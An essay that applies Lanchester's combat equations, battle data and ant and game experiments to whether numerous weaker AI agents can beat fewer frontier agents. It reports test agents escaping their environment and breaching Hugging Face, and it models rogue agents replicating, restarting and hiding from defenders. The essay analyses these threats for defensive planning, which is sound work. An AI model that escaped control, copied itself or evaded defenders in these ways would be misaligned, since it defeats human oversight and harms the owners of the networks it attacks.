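# Whether many cheap copies of weaker AI agents can offset a frontier capability edge

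## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to act over many steps. Because a model is software, whoever holds it can run many agents at once. When two groups of agents come into conflict, one may have the more capable model and the other more agents. How many weaker agents would it take to make up for one stronger agent, and would any number be enough?

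Suppose a government agency and an AI company defend computer networks with 3,000 copies of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence at the time. They face 60,000 rogue agents, which are AI agents that run, and perhaps copy themselves, outside the control of any responsible person or organisation. The evaluation group METR has analysed this possibility under the name "rogue replication". The rogue agents use an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so a rogue copy is worse than a defending copy at most of the relevant tasks, such as finding and repairing software flaws or tracing an intruder. The question is whether the rogue agents' twenty-to-one advantage in numbers makes up for their weaker capabilities.

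Defenders do not always have access to the better model. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to assess the attack, because safeguards on the American models it tried had blocked its requests.

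### Copies and the compute they need

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. Every copy of the same model uses the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so it starts with the same knowledge and skill. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their underlying model, their context (the instructions and records a copy is working from) and their scaffolding (the software that links the model to its tools).

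Training a model may take months and many thousands of chips, but further copies need no more training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts this with human experts, each of whom needs an education. A copy still needs memory, energy, a network connection, maintenance and compute, the processing capacity that people in the field often count in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip.

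*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an older essay, argues that the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies of it the training chips can run afterwards. Training compute grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, while the compute needed to run the model grows with size alone. If a developer increases both size and data tenfold, training takes about a hundred times as much compute, and running each copy takes ten times as much. The chips that trained the new model can therefore run ten times as many copies of it as the previous, smaller set of chips could run of the previous model. The argument assumes that the extra compute goes into size and data.

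A fixed amount of compute can run more copies of a smaller model. In the experiments of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the small version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 occupied one H100, the medium version two and the large version eight. Eight chips can therefore hold the large model once or the small one eight times. The number of agents can be higher, because a model held in memory can answer several agents in turn. In those experiments, up to eight agents at a time shared one server. But each agent waits longer as more of them share a chip, so a count of agents means little without the speed at which they run. For this reason, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve while keeping the experience acceptable to users.

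The same tradeoff appears in worldwide estimates. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly 2 billion. The two upper figures imply that the same chips can run about twelve cheap agents for every frontier agent, although the assumptions behind them may not match exactly. Falling prices also favor models that are some months old. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023, which leaves it at about 28% of the original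 cost after six months.

The chips that run each copy are only part of the cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), which defends small models, addresses the objection that economies of scale outweigh the savings from using them: an operator finds it harder to keep the servers of a small specialised model busy, and has to pay for set-up and skilled staff. The paper replies that scheduling software has improved and set-up costs are falling. Agents may also need equipment for testing their work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a team of 100 agents working on a single programming task occupied 100 isolated computing environments, 100 H100s used only to score the agents' work, and 40 larger chips, all for twelve hours.

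### What a capability edge can be

The capability edge is the amount by which one side's best model outperforms the other's on the tasks that matter in the conflict. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out. On that trend, a model six months behind is seven points behind. That gap alone isn't enough to predict how a fight would go, because a single score merges several kinds of advantage, which many copies of a weaker model might offset to very different degrees.

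Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, divide an agent's quality into core intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition, and point out that a gap can close on one of these while staying wide on another. When analyzing a conflict between populations of agents, it helps to sort the advantages by how a large group of weaker agents might counter them.

The stronger model may simply succeed more often at a task that both models can do. If it finds a usable flaw in a given program in 60 of 100 attempts, and the weaker model does so in 20, the weaker model can match the stronger one's successes, on average, by making three times as many attempts.

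The stronger model may instead be able to do something that the weaker one cannot do at all. If the weaker model's chance of success is truly zero, no number of copies will succeed. But testers can rarely tell zero from a very small chance. A model that succeeds 3% of the time will still fail a hundred attempts in a row in about one of every twenty such tests. If 60,000 copies of that model each made one attempt, about 1,800 would succeed. Claims that only the frontier model can do something therefore deserve some suspicion when the weaker copies are very numerous, and it matters a good deal how many attempts the claims are based on.

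Speed is a separate advantage from both capability and the number of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each at 50 times human thinking speed. If a job splits into fifty independent parts, fifty copies at ordinary speed finish it as quickly as one copy running at fifty times that speed. If each part depends on the one before, the extra copies don't help, and the fast copy finishes in a fiftieth of the time. The weaker agents may well be faster on equal chips, because a smaller model usually needs less arithmetic for each word it produces.

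### More copies or more effort

Someone with spare compute can run more copies of an agent or let one copy work for longer. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of AI systems that write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, expresses this tradeoff as kT ≤ C, where k is the number of independent attempts (quantity), T is the number of turns in each attempt (effort), and C is the maximum number of requests to the model.

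The researchers compared the two uses of the budget with the model GPT-5 on a set of such programming problems. For a system that breaks each problem into smaller goals, extra requests helped more in a single attempt up to about 1,200 requests, and beyond that two attempts worked better. For a plain agent that works step by step, the change came at 22 requests. The best split between quantity and effort therefore depends heavily on how the agent organises its work, even with the same model and problems.

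Whether cheap copies can offset a frontier edge is a question about k, the number of copies acting at once. Effort also matters, because the side with fewer copies may let each one think for longer, which in effect makes it a stronger opponent. The simplest convention is to count effort as part of each copy's strength and to use "numbers" only for k.

### What would count as offsetting the edge

People who disagree about whether numbers can offset ability sometimes have different outcomes in mind.

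The weaker side might merely survive. A rogue population survives if the defenders cannot remove its copies faster than it starts new ones. Removing it completely is hard, because one remaining agent with access to chips can start again. If the model is open-weight, its parameters also stay available for download even if the defenders stop the running copies and take away their chips.

A population of weaker agents might do serious damage. The amount depends on how many attacks succeed and how much each one harms its victims, regardless of what happens to the attackers. A population may shut down hospitals in the week before its last copy is gone, or survive for years on a few forgotten servers without harming anyone.

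Or the weaker side might prevail, which means taking control of what the two sides are fighting over, such as networks or data centres, or destroying the defenders' ability to resist. The weaker agents can survive by hiding and do damage by choosing undefended targets, but to prevail they have to overcome the stronger agents themselves at some point.

### Why people expect opposite answers

Many people find it obvious that a large enough group of agents will beat a small group, however capable its members. A defender has to stop every attack, while the attackers need only some of theirs to succeed, and even the best defender cannot watch every point of entry at once. If an agent breaks in once in a hundred tries, ten thousand copies making one attempt each should produce about a hundred successes. Losing copies matters little because replacing one takes only the compute to start another.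 Sharp and colleagues also allow that several competent but limited agents may outperform a single more advanced one, particularly when they use different models, tools or roles.

Others find it just as obvious that no number of weak players adds up to one strong player. A thousand chess beginners who vote on every move still lose to a grandmaster, because hardly any of them sees the right move and the majority outvotes those who do. Copies of one model are at a further disadvantage because they tend to miss the same things. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* reached its estimate of 7 million digital workers by dividing the text that AI models process in a day by the amount a human worker gets through, and it covered only tasks that AI could already solve. The 7 million would contribute nothing to any other task. The stronger side can also use its ability before an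 attack. If one of its copies finds and repairs a flaw, the repair can protect every machine that installs it, and the ten thousand burglars may lose their one chance in a hundred.

### Where evidence can come from

Populations of AI agents have hardly ever fought each other. In one of the few recorded clashes, an Anthropic experiment gave three copies of the same model incompatible tasks on a shared machine, and no side had an edge in ability or numbers. The incidents in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* involved groups of agents acting against companies and software maintainers, with no rival AI agents to stop them.

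Studies of how people might respond to rogue AI also leave open how many weak agents equal a strong one. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials meeting during a global cyberattack by rogue agents. They found that they badly needed to know who was behind the attack. That is useful for planning, but an exercise of this kind cannot measure how far numbers make up for ability. In a 2025 RAND paper on technical options for countering a rogue AI, Vermeer considered specialised programs that would hunt it down, and judged the idea speculative, with uncertain effect on a sophisticated opponent.

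That leaves military theorists' mathematics for armies and fleets, the record of cheap drones and of botnets (large sets of hijacked devices under one operator), and experiments that compare many attempts by a weak model with a few by a strong one. Each fits AI agents only in part. A drone cannot make another drone, and a hijacked router carries out commands without planning. The experiments use real AI agents, but mostly on fixed tasks, where no opponent changes the problem between attempts.

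## Lanchester's laws: when numbers count once and when they count squared

In the autumn of 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote a series of articles about aircraft in war, later collected as *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Two of them give equations for how a force's strength depends on the number and quality of its fighters. M. Osipov reached similar equations in Russia at about the same time.

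In Lanchester's laws, the value of numbers depends on whether units can concentrate, meaning that several can act against the same opponent at the same time. If both sides can concentrate, numbers count squared, and a twenty-to-one advantage in numbers makes up for opponents who are each 400 times as effective. If they cannot, numbers count once, and the same advantage makes up for opponents who are each 20 times as effective.

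### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose that R red units fight G green units. In an hour, one red unit destroys r green units on average, and one green unit destroys g red units. Both r and g are usually small fractions: if r is 0.01, a red unit needs about a hundred hours to destroy one opponent. If every unit can always find a target, red's losses depend only on how many green units are shooting and how well they shoot, and green's losses depend in the same way on red:

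dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two numbers change, and the minus signs mean that they fall. Finding the winner doesn't require following the fight hour by hour. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dR/dG = gG / rR, and therefore rR dR = gG dG

Adding up these small changes from the start of the fight to any later moment (integrating both sides) gives

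rR² − gG² = constant

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that the quantity rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, red wins, because the quantity would be negative if red reached zero while green still had units. MacKay calls rR² and gG² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Each is a side's effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is why Lanchester called the result the n-square law.

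Numbers count squared because a larger force deals more damage and also spreads the enemy's damage over more units, so each unit lasts longer. Lanchester illustrated this with a machine-gunner who can do as much damage in a given time as sixteen riflemen. Under the square law, replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 gunners, not the 63 that firepower alone would suggest. With 250 gunners, four enemy riflemen shoot at each one, so a gunner survives a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does the work of four riflemen instead of sixteen.

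This assumes that every unit on a side can attack at the same time. It also assumes that targets don't get harder to find as they become scarce, so the whole opposing force can still fire on the last few units.

Lanchester also described a fight as even when both sides lose the same share of their force. If 500 men with better rifles lose 100 while 1,000 men with worse rifles lose 200, each side has lost a fifth, and the ratio between them is unchanged.

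### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

When soldiers fought with swords, Lanchester argued, a general who brought twice as many men to one part of the field could not bring twice as many swords to bear. One man faced one man, and the rest stood behind. Call the number of duels under way D. Red loses units at the rate gD and green at the rate rD. Dividing one rate by the other cancels D, and what stays constant is

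rR − gG

Under the linear law, extra units help by replacing losses, but they don't increase the damage dealt at any given moment or protect the other units.

Unaimed fire leads to the same law. Suppose green cannot see individual red units and fires into an area where it knows red to be. The more red units there are in the area, the more of them each shot hits on average, so red's losses are proportional to its own numbers as well as green's. If red is also firing blind, green's losses depend on both numbers in the same way. Both loss rates then contain the product R × G, which cancels when one rate is divided by the other, so rR − gG again stays constant (with r and g now adjusted for the size of the area). A larger force fires more shots, but each enemy shot also hits more of its units, which cancels one of the two benefits that numbers bring under aimed fire. MacKay adds that spreading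 out over a larger area weakens the enemy's fire in proportion.

Which law applies can decide a battle. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen, with the gunners again sixteen times as effective. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and the gunners win. If the riflemen advance until they can target individual gunners, the square law applies. Even if half of them die on the way, the remaining 600 win, with a strength of 600² = 360,000 against 16 × 100² = 160,000 for the gunners. Against such an effective weapon, the more numerous side has to close the distance, even if it takes very heavy losses.

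### The numbers exponent and the break-even ratio

Real battles may fall between these cases or outside them. The military analyst Jerome Bracken therefore proposed a general form, which MacKay also presents:

dR/dt = −g R^q G^p

dG/dt = −r R^p G^q

The exponent p sets how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they depend on its own. The same steps as before show that rR^α − gG^α stays constant, where α = 1 + p − q. The numbers exponent α is the power to which numbers are raised in a side's fighting strength. Aimed fire has p = 1 and q = 0, so α = 2. Unaimed fire has p = 1 and q = 1, so α = 1 (MacKay's text gives 0 here, a misprint).

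Let green be the stronger type, and let E, the effectiveness ratio, be g divided by r: how many times faster one stronger unit removes opponents than one weaker unit does. The fight is even when rR^α = gG^α. Rearranging gives the break-even ratio, the number of weaker units per stronger unit at which neither side has the advantage:

R/G = E^(1/α)

The table applies the formula to an effectiveness ratio of 9. Its last column gives 20^α, the largest effectiveness ratio that a twenty-to-one advantage in numbers can match. The value α = 0.7 follows from p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, which MacKay quotes from Dean Hartley's statistical analysis of many past battles.

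| Kind of fight | α | Weaker units per stronger unit at E = 9 | Largest E that 20 to 1 can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire (square law) | 2 | 3 | 400 |
| Duels or unaimed fire (linear law) | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Hartley's average of past battles | 0.7 | about 23 | about 8 |

As α falls towards zero, the break-even ratio grows without limit. At α = 0, which analysts call the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's, so adding units mostly adds casualties.

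### 300 strong units against 950 weak ones

In this example, 300 units with an effectiveness ratio of 9 fight 950 weaker ones. The force sizes come from a RAND report discussed in the section on drones. Setting r = 1 and g = 9 keeps the arithmetic simple.

Under the square law, the weaker side's strength is 950² = 902,500 and the stronger side's is 9 × 300² = 810,000, so the weaker side wins. The difference, 92,500, is the square of the number of its survivors, which means it has about 304 units left after losing about 646 to destroy 300.

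Under the linear law, the weaker side's strength is 950 and the stronger side's is 9 × 300 = 2,700, so the stronger side now wins. The difference is 1,750, and each stronger unit contributes 9, so about 194 of the 300 survive.

With the same forces and weapons, the 950 win under the square law if E is below about 10, but under the linear law only if E is below about 3.2. If E lies between those values, the winner depends on which law applies.

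The square-law result is also sensitive to small changes in numbers. The break-even number is 900, so with 890 weaker units instead of 950, the stronger side wins with about 45 left. Chance could easily overturn a margin this thin. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, point out that Lanchester's equations leave out luck, bad weather, equipment failure and misjudgement, so the side with the initial advantage always wins. They added random fluctuations to the square law and calculated the probability that an attacker with three times the defender's numbers would win. That probability depended mainly on the relative effectiveness of the two sides and on how many losses each would tolerate before giving up.

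### What dividing a force does

Under the square law, a large force loses much of its value if its opponent can fight it one part at a time. In MacKay's example, red has 200 units and green has 100, but each green unit is three times as effective. If all the units fight at once, red's strength is 200² = 40,000 and green's is 3 × 100² = 30,000, so red wins with 100 units left.

Now suppose green fights the two halves of the red force one after the other. In the first battle, 100 green units face 100 red ones, and green wins with about 82 left. Those 82 defeat the second hundred and end with about 58. Red loses all its units, although it started with the same number and quality as before. In general, splitting a force into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its fighting strength by N. If both sides split in the same way and fight two identical battles at the same time, the outcome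 is the same as in one battle.

In the scenario of 60,000 rogue agents against 3,000 defenders, suppose that the square law applies and that a defender is 100 times as effective as a rogue agent. The rogue side's strength is then 60,000², or 3.6 billion, and the defenders' is 100 × 3,000², or 0.9 billion, so the rogue agents win easily if they all fight at once. If they arrive in four equal waves and the whole defence meets each wave in turn, the two sides are even. With five waves, the defenders win.

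In the extreme case, where the rogue agents arrive one at a time, the formula gives the defenders a total loss of about a tenth of one unit against all 60,000. Lanchester concluded that small detachments that meet an overwhelming force in the open, one after another, add practically nothing to their side's strength, however many there are. He excluded forces that are hidden or dug in, because the larger side can't bring all its weapons to bear on them.

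Rogue agents may have good reasons to attack a few at a time, such as avoiding notice. But they then lose the squared advantage of numbers, so their total number is a poor guide to the strength of any particular attack.

### When a small force has more targets than it can use

Aimed fire does not guarantee the square law. MacKay considers a very large force of weak units against a small force of much better ones. In the early stages there are so many weak units around each strong one that the strong units never lack a target. The weak units, meanwhile, get in each other's way or cannot all reach the enemy, and so cannot make their numbers tell. He writes this as

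dR/dt = −gG × R/R₀

dG/dt = −rG

where R₀ is the weak side's starting number. The second equation contains the important assumption. Each strong unit is at risk as if only one opponent were attacking it, whether the weak side has a thousand units or a million.

Solving the equations shows that the strong side wins at least the early stages if it would clearly win under the linear law, meaning that gG is much larger than rR at the start. If 3,000 defenders face 60,000 rogue agents and each defender is 100 times as effective as a rogue agent, the equations predict that about 4,900 rogue agents remain when half the defenders are gone. If the crowding then ends and the square law takes over, the remaining 1,500 defenders still win, because their square-law strength is 225 million against about 24 million. The same defenders would have lost if the square law had applied from the beginning. MacKay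 warns that the small force can also lose in the later stages, when the surviving weak units have room to concentrate.

A side that relies on numbers therefore needs many of its weak units to be able to aim at a strong one at the same time, not just one by one.

### How well the laws fit real battles

The best-known success of the square law is the battle of Iwo Jima, in which American forces took the island from Japan in 36 days in 1945. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that the law closely reproduced the daily number of American troops in action. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work with modern computing and measured the fit by R², where 1 is a perfect fit. The square law scored 0.994, the linear law 0.903 and the logarithmic law 0.941. When the exponents were free to vary, the best fit was p = 1.05 and q = 0, almost exactly the square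 law.

The fitted effectiveness ratio at Iwo Jima was about 5 in favour of the Japanese defenders. There were 21,500 of them, so under the square law the Americans needed roughly 48,000 troops to break even. They landed 54,000 and added 19,000 within the first week. If the square law governed the battle, the Americans' greater numbers overcame a large advantage in quality.

That condition is a serious caveat. The analysis uses only American records, and its daily Japanese strengths come from the equations rather than from historical data. Many other pairs of exponents also produced an R² above 0.99, because a smoothly declining curve is easy to match. Stymfal also calculated the Japanese defenders' effectiveness for each day and found that it varied a lot and tended to fall, whereas Lanchester assumed it was constant.

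The fits also show that the estimate of effectiveness depends on which law is used. A Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as an American one under the square law, but equally effective under the linear law. An analyst who measures E under one law and uses it in the other will get the break-even number badly wrong.

Predicting the next day's losses is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole battle afterwards. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to Iwo Jima and to Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between German and Soviet forces. For Iwo Jima, the square law reached an R² of 0.93 when fitted to all the preceding days, but only 0.74 and 0.57 when fitted to the last two or three. For Kursk, R² was negative for both armies in every version of the test, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average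 daily loss.

Other studies of Kursk and the 1944 German winter offensive in the Ardennes had similar results. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, combined soldiers, armoured vehicles, tanks and artillery into one measure of strength. Their models explained only about 30% of the variation in losses in the Ardennes, and no law fit much better than the others. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) reviews the earlier work and finds that none of the classical laws fits consistently, and that the best fit can change between phases of the same battle.

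In one analysis of Kursk, Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops fighting on a given day. The linear law fit best, with an R² of 0.62, against 0.29 for the square law. It seems to matter a good deal whether one counts all units or only those in contact with the enemy.

MacKay suspects that the poor fits are partly due to which battles leave good records. The square law describes constant slaughter with everyone engaged, when nobody collects accurate daily figures. Good figures, where they exist, probably come from a series of small separate engagements. This defence of the mathematics is plausible, but it also suggests that the conditions for the square law are rare.

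*Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition* (Hartley, 1990) compared starting strengths and casualties in more than 850 battles fought between 280 BC and 1973. A side's losses grew with its own numbers to the power 0.75 and with the enemy's to the power 0.40, which gives an α of 0.65. Later estimates of the two exponents, 0.75 and 0.45, give the 0.7 in the table. Under both sets of estimates, numbers are worth less than they would be in a series of duels.

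Hartley did not propose a mechanism that would produce these exponents and described the result as an average of unknown processes. Most of the records contain only starting strengths and final losses. A large army often keeps many of its troops out of the fighting, which would make numbers look less valuable than they are for the troops in contact. Hartley also found that the Iwo Jima data fit this mixed law as well as they fit the square law. The exponents therefore describe reasonably well what happened on average when commanders fought as they did, but they are a poor guide to a single battle.

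Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from several air campaigns in the RAF's journal *Air Power Review* and found that air combat does not follow a square law. Lanchester had expected it to, because aircraft can attack one opponent from above, below and every side. The researchers instead found a consistent difference between attack and defence. The next section describes tests of the laws on fighting ants and in a video game.

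Together, the tests give little reason to assume α = 2 for an unfamiliar kind of conflict. A cautious range for α is about 0.7 to 2. With an effectiveness ratio of 9, matching each stronger unit then takes between 3 and 23 weaker ones.

### What could count as a unit among AI agents

Researchers have applied Lanchester's equations to market competition, animal behaviour and network security. The first difficulty in applying them to populations of AI agents is deciding what R and G should count.

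Counting sections of ten instead of single soldiers does not change which side wins. MacKay shows that grouping N soldiers into one unit divides their number by N, multiplies their effectiveness by N, and divides the enemy's effectiveness against them by N, so both sides' fighting strengths shrink by the same factor. By the same reasoning, AI agents can be counted as single copies or as teams of ten, unless the copies gain something by working as a team.

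The argument for squaring numbers assumes that ten soldiers take ten times as long to destroy as one, which may be false for AI agents. Suppose that a server runs twelve copies of a weak model and that a defender who finds one of them can shut down the whole server. The copies still do the work of twelve, but the defender has only one target to remove, so one of the two reasons for squaring their number no longer applies. The sensible unit to count is whatever a single successful action removes. Depending on the defenders' methods, that could be a process, a server, a cloud account or every machine with a certain flaw.

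Another mistake is to convert quality into numbers before applying the law. MacKay describes a practice of counting 20 tanks as 30 soldiers each and adding them to 1,000 troops to get 1,600 units. Applying the square law to that total squares the tanks' quality as well as their number. People who count AI agents in "worker equivalents" could easily make the same mistake. Under the square law, 300 agents with an effectiveness ratio of 9 would narrowly lose to 950 ordinary agents, but counting them as 2,700 ordinary agents makes them appear to win easily.

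MacKay shows that under the square law, a mixed force's strength is its total number of units squared, times their average effectiveness. A hundred agents with an effectiveness of 9 have a strength of 90,000. Adding a hundred agents with an effectiveness of 1 raises the strength to 200,000, mostly because the enemy now wastes half its fire on the weak ones. Lanchester's own rule for mixed forces gives 160,000, which MacKay considers an error. So the side with the better model may also want cheap copies of weaker ones, at least if its opponents can't tell the strong agents from the weak ones.

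### Losses that do not last

In Lanchester's equations, a destroyed unit never returns. Liang and Zhong describe the model as a closed system without reinforcements. But rogue copies are easy to restart. If defenders stop each copy once a day and a restart takes six minutes, the rogue side loses less than half a percent of its working time. Its numbers hardly change, so the defenders could keep stopping copies at this rate for years without winning.

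A loss matters only if the side that suffers it can't quickly replace what it lost. For rogue agents, that might be chips, hijacked machines, paid accounts or stolen passwords. Defenders using the equations should count those things, not running processes. Likewise, a rogue agent that crashes a defending copy achieves little if the copy is running again a minute later.

Replacement can also go into the equations directly. MacKay notes that versions with growth and reinforcement are easy to solve. Suppose that each rogue copy starts b new copies an hour, and that the rogue agents do not attack the defenders at all. Then

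dR/dt = bR − gG

If 3,000 defenders each remove two rogue copies an hour, and each rogue copy starts a new one every ten hours, a population of 60,000 rogue copies exactly replaces the 6,000 it loses each hour. A larger population grows, and a smaller one shrinks to nothing. The break-even ratio is g/b, where g is the number of copies each defender removes per hour and b is the number each rogue copy starts per hour. Here it is 20 rogue copies per defender, and doubling the defenders' speed doubles it. Numbers count once because this threshold is proportional to the number of defenders, not to its square.

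The picture changes again if the defenders spend most of their time searching. Their rate of success then falls as the rogue copies become rarer, as in unaimed fire, and the equation becomes

dR/dt = bR − gGR/A

where A stands for the size of the space in which the copies can hide. Both terms are now proportional to R. Whether the population grows depends on whether b is larger than gG/A, and its size has dropped out entirely. A hundred well-hidden copies would survive under the same conditions as a hundred thousand, and moving into a larger hiding space would help them more than multiplying. Both equations leave out the limit that available chips put on growth, so they describe the early course of a conflict better than its end.

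### Effectiveness as a rate

Effectiveness in Lanchester's sense is the rate at which one unit removes opposing units. Benchmark scores don't measure this rate, so a model that solves three times as many security problems as another would not necessarily shut down three times as many opponents per hour. Measuring E would require running the two kinds of agents against each other and counting each side's permanent losses. The Iwo Jima fits suggest that even these counts give a usable value of E only when combined with an estimate of α.

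The equations also assume that each side is trying to destroy the other. A rogue agent that only hides or attacks third parties removes no defenders, so its r is zero and the defenders win the war of attrition by definition, no matter how much damage the agent does.

Finally, E has to stay roughly constant throughout the conflict, but between software agents it can change overnight. Once one defender finds a way to detect rogue copies, all the defenders can use it, and it may work on nearly every copy. The resulting losses are proportional to the rogue side's numbers and hardly depend on how many defenders there are. This resembles the logarithmic law, with α near zero, where extra copies add almost no advantage. A rogue agent that discovers a flaw shared by all the defenders' systems would put the defenders in the same position.

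Without stable units, lasting losses or steady rates, no quantity stays constant during the conflict, and there are no values to put into E^(1/α). "Twenty weak agents are worth one strong one" then has no definite meaning. One can still ask how many agents can act against the same opponent at once, because that question doesn't depend on the equations.

The terms do have a clear meaning when two populations fight over a fixed set of machines. The unit is a machine, a loss is a machine that changes hands, and effectiveness is the number of machines that one unit captures per hour. But capture differs from destruction, because every machine that one side loses joins the other:

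dR/dt = rR − gG

dG/dt = gG − rR

Red gains ground whenever rR is larger than gG, so the break-even ratio is E itself. Numbers count only once, even though every unit can attack freely without waiting for a turn. If 950 weaker units face 300 that are nine times as effective, the weaker side captures 950 machines in the time the stronger side captures 2,700. The 300 win a contest they would have lost under the square law.

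## How the setting limits the use of numbers

The number of units that can attack the same opponent at once depends a good deal on where they fight. In 1993 the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge applied Lanchester's laws to ants. They predicted that the square law would hold on open ground, where a crowd can surround its opponents, so large armies would do well. In a tunnel, only the front of the crowd can reach the enemy, so they expected a series of duels in which the linear law would hold and strong individuals would do better.

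Biologists have used the idea to explain why army ants hunt in large numbers with workers smaller than their prey, and why ant species with small workers compete better in the open than in confined spaces. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, suspected that numbers matter less among animals than the idea implies, even in the open. A rifle kills without shielding its owner, but an ant's size and jaws help it both kill and survive. An ant that kills three times as fast as its opponent may also be three times as hard to kill, which would make its effectiveness ratio 9. The same could hold for AI agents, since skill at finding flaws in other systems also helps an agent repair its own.

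They also expected diminishing returns, because the tenth ant around one victim adds less than the second. In one of their examples, attackers reach half their maximum killing rate when they outnumber their victims three to one. Nine attackers per victim kill only three times as fast as one, and adding more can never make the killing more than four times as fast.

### Knights, swordsmen and ants

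In 2003, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons knew of no study that had checked Lanchester's models against casualties in animal fights. Lymbery, Webber and Didham tested the prediction about terrain in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), first in the strategy game Age of Empires II and then with live ants.

In the game, nine Teutonic Knights, a strong type of infantry, fought growing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. On featureless ground, the knights beat up to 50 swordsmen, or about 5.6 per knight. When barriers of water funnelled the swordsmen, the knights beat up to 70, or about 7.8 per knight.

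The barriers seem to have moved the fight only part of the way towards duels. If the square law held exactly in the open, the break-even ratio of 5.6 swordsmen per knight implies that a knight was about 31 times as effective as a swordsman. In pure duels, nine knights would then have matched about 280 swordsmen, far more than the 70 they matched with the barriers. The increase from 50 swordsmen in the open to 70 with the barriers corresponds to a drop in the exponent on numbers from 2 to about 1.7, presumably because several swordsmen could still reach each knight between the barriers.

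In the live test, the researchers put 20 Australian meat ants, each about 8 millimetres long, into a plastic container with between 5 and 200 Argentine ants, each about 2 millimetres long. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. More meat ants died as the number of Argentine ants grew, but fewer died in the containers with strips than in the bare ones.

The researchers were counting deaths among the strong ants, and the terrain never changed the winner. According to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, the meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one, so the experiment never reached the break-even ratio. The results imply an effectiveness ratio of at least 100 if the square law applied, or at least 10 if the ants fought duels, but they don't show which was the case. One-on-one tests gave little help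 because, as ZME Science reported, a lone meat ant showed no interest in attacking a lone Argentine ant.

Fewer ants could also have died among obstacles because the strips made the Argentine ants arrive in small groups, which would help the strong side even if each group fought in the open. The experiment supports the direction of the prediction, but it doesn't show how many more weak fighters are needed to offset a given advantage in strength.

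### Free-for-alls and swarms

Fea, Boisseau and colleagues (2020), in *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels*, studied what happens to an advantage when more fighters join. They used the computer-controlled players in the game StarCraft 2, which gather resources, build armies and fight until only one is left. The advantaged player had either units that could absorb 20% more damage or a higher difficulty setting, which made it develop faster. It fought between one and six rivals, in 30 battles for each set-up.

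The favoured player won duels much more often than it would have on equal terms. This gain shrank as the number of rivals grew, and in matches with more than four players the favoured player won less often than it would have on equal terms. Fea and colleagues suggest that it may have conquered more territory than it could manage, or worn itself out by attacking too much.

They removed these possibilities in another experiment, which began with finished armies next to each other on flat ground. The favoured player had advanced units and its rivals had basic ones. With armies of equal value, the favoured player won so overwhelmingly that the researchers gave each rival an army worth 50% more. The advantage of better units again declined as the number of rivals grew.

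These were free-for-alls in which the rivals also fought each other, so the study doesn't show what happens when a crowd unites against one strong opponent. It is more relevant to conflicts among several independent parties, such as rival rogue populations competing for the same servers. In those conflicts, the strongest party may lose part of its edge even if nobody organises against it.

*Pick Two* (Vanlyssel and Anwar, 2026) simulates a crowd that does fight on one side. It is based on an internet puzzle with nine groups of animals, including 10,000 rats, 50 eagles, 15 wolves, ten crocodiles, three bears and one human hunter with a rifle. The player chooses two groups to protect a person from the other seven. The researchers simulated 500 battles for each of the 36 possible pairs, 18,000 in total.

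A single rat did very badly against any other single animal. But 10,000 rats beat every other group, often with thousands left, and every pair that protected the person included the rats. When the researchers halved all the groups, only pairs with rats still worked, though less reliably. At a fifth of the original numbers, almost every pair failed.

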